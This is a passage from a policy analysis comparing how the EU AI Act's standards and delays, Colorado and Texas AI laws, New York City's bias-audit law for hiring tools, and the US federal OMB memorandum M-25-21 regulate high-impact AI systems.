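The Court of Justice of the European Union has twice considered the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), a building firm sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt, after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre built on the supplier's crushed stone. The firm argued that the stone did not meet the European standard in the contract. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. But it confirmed that the standard was not compulsory and that manufacturers could prove compliance by other means. It also held that the presumption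 gained by meeting a standard, which helps a product reach the market, did not oblige the Irish courts to treat the stone as fit for sale in a contract dispute.

Under the second half of that ruling, the presumption should protect the Ghent company against a market surveillance authority, but a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination could probably still argue that the software was unfair, whatever standard it followed.

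*Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) concerned public access to the standards, which the standards bodies sell. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, but a trade union, for example, that wants to know what the law requires of hiring software now has a strong claim to see any AI standard cited in the Official Journal.

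Both rulings make it harder to treat these texts as purely technical. Deciding how large a gap between groups of applicants to tolerate is partly a political choice, and it may fall to committees of experts, many of them from industry. The rulings also give the Commission a reason to check drafts closely before citing them, which takes time.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse many of its procedures to meet Article 17, but it has to add those specific to the Act, such as reporting serious incidents to authorities and managing changes that could trigger a new conformity assessment. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office signalled in May 2024 that the international standard did not completely match the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own risk criteria and leave out controls if it gives a reason,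 whereas Article 17 lists items that every provider of a high-risk system must have.

CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. Sources date it differently because they count different events. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and only this citation creates a presumption of conformity. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, had already advertised the standard as providing that presumption on 23 July, before the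 citation.

EN 18286 covers a company's procedures, so the Ghent company still has no presumption that its training data, accuracy or human oversight are adequate. For high-risk systems, Article 40 also attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but the quality management requirement, Article 17, is in Section 3. On a strict reading, a standard on quality management therefore confers no presumption at all. The legislators evidently disagreed, since a paragraph they added to Article 40 in 2026 mentions a presumption for "Sections 2 and 3". An authority is unlikely to take the strict view after the Commission has cited the standard, but a court could be asked to decide.

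### How the deadline moved

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was final. The first request addressed the topics in the proposal, as the Commission notes in the amended version, so the committees began work on a text that was still changing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the deadlines. CEN and CENELEC missed the first, in April 2025. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that too. Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that on 30 October they announced measures to speed up the quality-management standard.

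In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in its Digital Omnibus package. Under its draft, the duties would start once standards and other support were available, or on set final dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. They had to finish before August 2026, when the original duties would otherwise apply. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an agreement expected in late April was delayed over the list of products that EU safety law covers.

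According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The two presidents signed the text on 8 July, the Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The Parliament's research service incorrectly gives 29 May as the date on which the two institutions adopted it.

The duties for systems on the Annex III list, including the Ghent software, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

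Article 111 exempts a system from the high-risk duties if it reached the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, one lawfully sold unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. The Ghent company can therefore keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment if it launches in November 2027, but it needs the full compliance file if it waits until January 2028. The law itself creates delivery pressure, because the company benefits from releasing before it has done the work. The exemption also gives it a reason to put off improvements that an authority might call significant. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

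### Arguments over the delay

In recital 40, the legislators argue that standards, substitute specifications, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that applying the duties on time risked a significant increase in costs. This is plausible, particularly for small companies. A provider that built its own method of testing for bias in the summer of 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standard appeared, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, whose credit-scoring systems are on the Annex III list, were relieved. *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, adds that large technology companies lobbied for more time and that most member states supported adjusting the timetable. Some civil society organisations saw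 the delay as a retreat from hard-won rights.

The standards are voluntary, and the duties to test hiring software before selling it and to keep signed test reports do not depend on them. The legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed the ones that need more technical detail. Article 41 also allows the Commission to write common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards, when the standards bodies miss their deadline. The Commission had not done so when the legislators cited the lack of such specifications as one reason for the delay.

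Critics also have some grounds for saying that the delay rewarded lateness. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and when the committees overran, companies gained sixteen more months to comply. There is no good evidence that anyone slowed the work deliberately. But a provider that spent money to be ready for August 2026 now competes with rivals that waited, and next time it may wait too.

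Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the regulation from the opposite position, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy time. She is largely right about the core requirements, since Articles 9 to 15 are almost unchanged, but the other changes are more than cosmetic. The regulation moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into machinery law, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and cut the maximum fines for small mid-caps.

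By the summer of 2026, some postponement was hard to avoid. Digital Watch had reported in February that several member states had not yet named the bodies that would enforce the rules, and p is close to zero for a duty that nobody enforces. Fixed dates are at least an improvement on the Commission's proposal, under which late standards could have delayed the duties automatically.

The same problem may arise again. According to the European Parliament, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development in October 2026. EN 18286 took 94 days to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by the end of August 2027 for them to be cited by 2 December, and providers would have about three months from adoption to apply them.

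## Colorado and Texas: legal protection for following a voluntary framework

Colorado and Texas wrote protections for companies that the state attorney general accuses of breaking the law, whereas the EU's presumption of conformity helps a company before it sells a system. Neither state required companies to adopt NIST's framework, but a company that had followed it could use that in its defence. The Texas law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Colorado replaced its version before anyone enforced it, and the new act, due to start on 1 January 2027, contains no such protection.

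### What Colorado offered in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, such as one on a job, a home or a loan. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential impact as well as unlawful differential treatment, so it did not have to be intentional.

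The act gave deployers a way to show that they had met its vague standard of "reasonable care". A deployer had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment at least once a year, check annually that the system was not discriminating, and tell people when it was using AI to decide about them. If it refused someone, it had to give reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal. A deployer that did all this, and followed any rules the attorney general added, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have needed evidence that it had not.

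NIST's framework was relevant only to the first of these duties. The programme had to be reasonable given the deployer's size, systems and data, and given NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. Documenting compliance with NIST's framework was not enough on its own to earn a company the presumption.

The affirmative defence was for companies that had already broken the act. A company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The defence listed NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, although the clause on programmes listed them as alternatives. Read literally, the wording required a company relying on the two named texts to comply with both. The company might have argued that NIST's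 framework alone qualified under the next clause, which accepted "another" recognised framework.

The impact assessment was the part of the act most like a deployment gate, though the resemblance was weak. It had to analyse the risks of discrimination and list any metrics the deployer used, but the act set no minimum results for those metrics and did not require anyone to approve the assessment. The deployer had to hand it over only if the attorney general asked for it. After a substantial modification, the deployer had ninety days to complete a new assessment, and could use the changed model to reject applicants in the meantime.

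### How Colorado replaced the act

The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, but in 2025 the legislature delayed them to 30 June 2026. On 17 March, a work group strongly supported by Governor Jared Polis proposed a replacement (Mondaq, 2026). In April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the attorney general, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement.

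Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing worry about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's own delay. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive".

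The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, and the new act did not change the 30 June start date for the 2024 act's duties, so they appear to have been legally in force since then. But only the attorney general could enforce them, and Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce them over the summer. By 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) was calling the old act "never implemented" in *A view from DC*.

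The new act covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It removes the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It also drops the risk management programme, impact assessment, presumption and affirmative defence, and does not mention NIST or ISO.

Most of the remaining requirements concern what companies tell people. A deployer must give notice before it uses the technology and, within thirty days of an adverse outcome, explain the decision and the technology's role in it. On request, it must tell the person how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by someone with authority to override the decision. The reviewer may not simply default to the system's output. The attorney general must allow sixty days to cure a violation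 if he thinks a cure is possible, unless the company broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. The right to cure expires in 2030.

The attorney general must also adopt rules by 1 January. His office filed a first draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Business groups wanted more time, and in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules. The office kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

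Crenshaw objects that this statement does not bind future enforcement. That is true, and a careful company would not rely on it, but the statement still suggests that ordinary breaches will go unpunished for a while. The budget suggests the same. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit might delay the act's start date.

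### What Texas offers

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that Texas borrowed Colorado's vocabulary but imposed fewer and much narrower obligations. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, does not by itself prove that intent. Companies have no general duty to run a risk programme or assess a system's impact.

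The attorney general has to prove the violation. The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework, and the attorney general has to rebut that presumption.

Under a separate clause, a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovered the violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review requires substantial compliance with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework, so a company that finds the same fault by testing is protected without following any framework. The clause requires only that the company discover the violation, whereas Colorado's defence also required a cure. The act doesn't specify who must prove these facts, but a Texas court would probably treat the clause as an affirmative defence and put the burden on the company.

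A company can often avoid needing the defence by curing the violation. Before suing, the attorney general must send written notice and wait sixty days. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. The right to cure has no expiry date and no exception for knowing or repeated violations.

Otherwise, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. The attorney general can also seek an injunction. A licensing agency may suspend or revoke the company's licence if a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends doing so. The attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

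Texas can also let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without the usual licence. The Department of Information Resources grants this waiver together with any agency that would normally regulate the business, but they cannot waive the ban on intentional discrimination.

Federal law may yet limit these state laws. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas bill in June 2025, he wrote that agencies should act to protect the state's federal funding if federal law came to prohibit state enforcement.

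### One lender under both laws

Suppose an online lender with 300 employees uses a model to decide on personal loans in Colorado and Texas. This example uses a lender that is not a bank because both legislatures gave banks a separate route to compliance through banking rules. Among applicants with similar incomes and debts, the model approves 62 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants. When a state attorney general asks questions, the lender produces its NIST file, which contains a policy, a description of the model's purpose, test results by group, and a manager's signed decision to accept the remaining risk.

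Under Colorado's 2024 act, the file would have helped show that the lender's programme was reasonable. If the lender's assessments, notices and appeals were also in order, it would have had the presumption in its favour. But the file could also have helped the attorney general rebut that presumption. If the tests showed the 17-point gap in March and the manager signed in April, the signature would be good evidence that the lender knew of the risk and launched anyway. To use the affirmative defence, the lender would have had to find the gap through its own feedback, testing or review, and fix it.

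Neither protection would have applied if a rejected applicant had sued under another law, such as the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender could still have offered the file as ordinary evidence.

For decisions made in Colorado from January 2027, the file gives the lender almost no legal protection. The attorney general will ask whether the lender gave notice, explained its refusals within thirty days and offered human review. The lender's federal credit-denial notices will count if they also contain what the Colorado act requires. Any claim about the 17-point gap will fall under existing anti-discrimination law, and complying with the new act is no defence to such a claim.

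In Texas, the lender probably wins without the file, because the gap alone does not prove intent. But suppose an analyst's message shows that the team kept a postcode variable because it screened out Black neighbourhoods. If the attorney general sends a notice and the lender removes the variable, documents the change and rewrites its policy within sixty days, the state's case ends. The applicants the lender refused have no remedy under the act because it gives them no right to sue.

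The file matters only in the rare case where the lender fails to cure the violation and its internal review had already found the message. Even then, a credit-scoring model is not usually generative AI, so the lender would have to argue that NIST's general framework counts as "another" recognised one. That argument should succeed.

### Whether protection changes what companies do

Supporters of this approach can argue that it costs the state less than a permit system. Officials have to read every permit application, while under a safe harbour (a rule that protects those who meet its conditions) companies assemble the evidence themselves and the state looks at it only when something seems wrong. A safe harbour also gives lawyers something definite to tell their clients, and JD Supra described Colorado's presumption as a "compliance roadmap". I think the effect on testing is a better argument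 than cost. A company that tests for discrimination creates evidence against itself, and protecting companies that find their own violations gives them less reason to avoid testing.

The strength of the incentive depends on the likelihood and size of the penalty. In the terms of the earlier inequality, protection is worth at most pF. If the lender sees a 2 per cent chance of a $3 million penalty, even a perfect defence is worth only $60,000, which may not pay for one employee to maintain the file. A safe harbour therefore works best when the underlying duty is strict. Colorado's 2024 duty covered unintentional discrimination, so companies had a reason to seek protection. Texas requires intent and allows sixty days to cure, which leaves p close to zero for most lenders.

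The sum could change depending on how Texas courts count violations. IAPP reports that Representative Giovanni Capriglione, the bill's sponsor, said the law allows penalties for each violation. If each of 500 refused applicants counted as a separate uncurable violation, the minimum penalty would be $40 million. But the act prohibits developing or deploying a system with unlawful intent, so a court could treat one deployment as one violation.

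Older cybersecurity laws give companies stronger protection for following a framework. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a business whose security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity, has an affirmative defence when victims of a data breach sue it in tort. This is more useful than protection from one state official, because a large breach can bring thousands of claimants. Utah and Connecticut later passed similar laws. Their spread shows that legislators like the idea, but finding out whether protected companies suffer fewer breaches would require comparing them with similar companies elsewhere. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a comparable bill in 2024, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

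Research on employment law gives some support to the worry about paperwork. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) studied federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the existence of policies and grievance procedures, without examining whether these worked. A judge could treat a NIST file the same way, especially since the lender chose its own risk tolerance. Colorado's 2024 act guarded against this better than the Texas law does, because its defence required the company to fix the problem.

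The Colorado and Texas laws do not stop any deployment. Neither state gave an official the power to approve a system before launch, and neither required a company to hold back a model that had failed its own tests. The Texas clause also does not specify by when a company must reach substantial compliance with the framework. A lender that is behind schedule can launch on the promised date and work on its compliance documents afterwards, since a complaint may take months to arrive.

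## New York City: a compulsory audit before hiring software is used

New York City went further than Colorado or Texas by requiring an outside audit before certain AI systems can be used. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which is in charge of it, needed two rounds of public comment to settle the rules and began enforcement only on 5 July 2023.

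### What an employer must do first

Suppose an insurer in Manhattan wants to rank job applicants with the Ghent company's software. The EU's AI Act places most duties on the software's maker, but New York places them on the insurer. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the vendor is not responsible for the audit.

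The insurer must publish a summary of the audit on its website before it starts using the software. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the software and which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, but the insurer need not offer a human review to everyone who would prefer one.

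The audit expires after a year. If the insurer doesn't have a new one by then, it must stop using the software, even in the middle of a hiring round.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the insurer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, so the insurer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat once did.

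This is a legal gate with a clear trigger and a definite piece of evidence, the audit, but nobody approves or refuses the software's use based on it. The insurer does not send the audit to DCWP or wait for a reply, and it cannot apply for a waiver.

### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 500 men and 400 women apply to the insurer and the software puts forward 200 of the men and 112 of the women, the rates are 40 per cent and 28 per cent. The women's impact ratio is

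28% / 40% = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no passing score. The insurer can therefore publish its ratio of 0.70 and use the software after the notice period. DCWP states that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

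Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then finds the median score and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This can miss differences among the top scorers. If the insurer interviews only the top-scoring 5 per cent, almost everyone it interviews could be a man even if men and women score above the median equally often.

Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which can show gaps that don't appear in the broader figures. In the city's example, which has 2,571 applicants, the ratio for women as a whole is 0.979. The ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789, because the tool selected seven out of 17. This is the only ratio in the example below 0.80, and an auditor could leave it out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.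 The exclusion has a statistical justification, because one more selection among those 17 women would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. But the audit then gives no information about how the tool affects the smallest groups. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

The audit also does not have to measure age bias. It could therefore have missed the problem at iTutorGroup, a company that agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that had rejected all older applicants.

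An employer using a tool for the first time has no results of its own, so it may rely on an audit of other employers' data. The insurer's first audit could show how the software treated a bank's applicants in another city, whereas the hospital in the first section tried its triage tool on its own patients. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

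### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's rules define this phrase narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions people reached by other means.

The second test is easy to get round. If the insurer weights the software's score at 40 per cent, and an interview and a written exercise at 30 per cent each, it needs an audit. If it weights all three equally, it probably doesn't, although the software is identical. This is a form of reclassification, which US federal agencies can also use when they classify their own systems. A change of weights can be genuine, and an employer that relies less on an untested score has arguably done what the law's supporters wanted. But recruiters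 may still read the list from the top, whatever weights the written policy sets.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these has happened, because a New York employer that believes the law does not apply to it need not tell anyone. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a provider to register its exemption.

Wright and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to thirty minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers verified what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted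 notices.

The sample included disproportionately many employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers emailed afterwards.

Even a perfect search would not have shown that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have used one in a way the law did not cover. Others may not have heard of the law or may still have been looking for an auditor, and a few may have commissioned an audit without publishing it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied but could not determine how many were required to.

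One employer replied that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This is the study's clearest example of the law keeping a system out of use. Whether applicants benefited is less certain, since nobody has to audit the human recruiters who replace the software.

### Why an employer might hide an audit

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, though the ratios could also mean that hiring software is mostly fair by this measure. They cite interviews by Groves and colleagues in which auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the study began,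 another employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two categories, possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

The law gives employers a reason to keep an unfavorable audit private. If the insurer publishes a ratio of 0.70, it gives evidence to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and to any rejected applicant who wants to sue. New York has no equivalent of the protection Texas gives companies that discover their own violations. If the insurer keeps the audit private and uses the software anyway, it risks a city penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counting as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case could cost much more.

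Penalties of this size also do little to counter the pressure to finish hiring on time. Suppose the insurer's audit expires three weeks before a hiring round ends, and its recruiters would need 300 hours at $40 an hour to read the remaining applications themselves. Stopping use of the software would cost $12,000. Using it for another 21 days would cost at most $30,500 in penalties, if the city counts one violation a day. Leaving aside other losses, the insurer has a financial reason to stop only if it thinks the chance of paying the full amount is more than 39 per cent.

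### Enforcement by complaint

The chance of paying anything has been far lower than that, because DCWP mostly waited for complaints. The state's society of accountants reported in January 2024 that the agency had received no complaints (NYSSCPA, *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short*). Mayuga (2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*) told the city council that DCWP had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue with an "education-first approach".

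The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's public hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

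Better call handling would help only a little, because applicants rarely know they have anything to report. DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type and any notice they received. An applicant who received a notice may have those details, but then the employer has obeyed at least part of the law. If the insurer's software rejects someone who was given no notice, that person sees only a rejection email, which could just as easily have come from a recruiter.

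The Comptroller also repeated one of DCWP's few checks that did not start with a complaint. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. No court or tribunal has ruled on these, so the number of actual violations could be smaller. Still, differences of judgement alone do not explain so large a gap, and DLA Piper reports that DCWP staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

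All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The 17 potential violations were therefore among the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply. Neither DCWP's review nor the Comptroller's covered employers that had published nothing.

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified its reliance on complaints. The first claim is weak because the agency had found only one problem out of 17. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more technical help and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without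 complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

DCWP could have enforced the law more actively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no proactive investigatory powers, while Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement. The law's text lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation without a complaint, which supports Timko and Schmidt on that point. But the text does not specify how DCWP could make an employer hand over records that show whether the law covers its software.

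### A more active agency in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become DCWP's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the agency as more aggressive in his first ten months. Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased its budget and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division for complex investigations. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

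A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with an online portal for complaints. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. Applicants would still need to know about a tool before they could report it.

Connecticut's new act, SB5, borrows from the New York law. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that the act will require employers to notify people about hiring tools from October 2027, but will not require a bias audit. Courts may consider an employer's own anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case.

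Wright and colleagues recommend instead that the law cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and that employers be required to file their audits in a common repository. The insurer could then no longer avoid the audit by changing how much weight it gives the scores, and DCWP could look for missing audits without waiting for a rejected applicant to work out what had happened. Changing the definition would require new rules or a new law. In the meantime, DCWP's larger staff could start by asking big employers that have posted no audit which software they use and how they weight its scores.

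## US federal agencies: the April 2026 deadline to comply or stop

New York City's law sets conditions for employers, and a separate city department enforces them. The US government has set conditions for the AI that its own agencies use, but it leaves most of the enforcement to those agencies.

Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set the deadline in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB, the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply a set of safeguards to the AI uses that most affect people's rights or safety, or stop using the AI. In the same memorandum, Vought also told agencies to adopt AI faster and cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks".

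### Which uses are high-impact

The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that is binding or has legal, material or other significant effects on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, credit or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The same chatbot could therefore be high-impact when it assesses benefit claims but not when it summarises minutes. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and its safeguards do not bind the intelligence agencies.

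The memorandum presumes that uses in fifteen categories are high-impact. These include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, deciding who qualifies for benefits, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency official can rebut the presumption for a particular use by documenting why it does not meet the definition of high-impact and notifying the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time.

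Two passages about human involvement have caused much of the later argument. Vought writes that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", but he adds in a footnote that an AI tool can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, because its output may not be a principal basis for the decision.

### The seven minimum practices

An agency must complete two of the seven practices before it deploys a high-impact system. It must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce the risks. If it bought the system and cannot inspect the code, it can query the system and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

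The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. The official who accepts the remaining risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment.

The other five practices protect people while the system is in use:

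- monitoring for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or its setting
- regular training for the staff who operate it
- human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

These practices resemble the hospital's gate in the first section, but they have two weaknesses. They set no pass mark, so a tool with a 10 per cent error rate can satisfy the testing requirement if the responsible official accepts the risk. The memorandum also encourages agencies to give that decision to officials who are accountable for the "mission outcome" of the AI use. A federal manager who is responsible for clearing a backlog may have a strong interest in approving software that clears it, whereas the hospital's chief medical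 officer gained nothing from the triage tool.

Vought's memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a non-compliant system. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by the system cannot sue to enforce it. OMB can ask for an agency's records and pressure its leaders. In the earlier inequality, F is therefore zero, and the incentive to comply depends entirely on L, which here means trouble with OMB, Congress or the press.

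### What survived from the 2024 memorandum

Much of this comes from M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum, which M-25-21 replaced. M-24-10 already had the "principal basis" test, most of the safeguards, the same grounds for a waiver, and an order to comply or stop by 1 December 2024. It also required agencies to test whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, to notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 has no equivalent requirements.

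Two less visible changes made the gate easier to avoid. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a presumed high-impact use was not one, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now a less senior official can decide, and the chief AI officer provides the decision to OMB on request. (A summary table at the end of M-25-21 does list these decisions among the things agencies report to OMB, so the text is not entirely consistent.)

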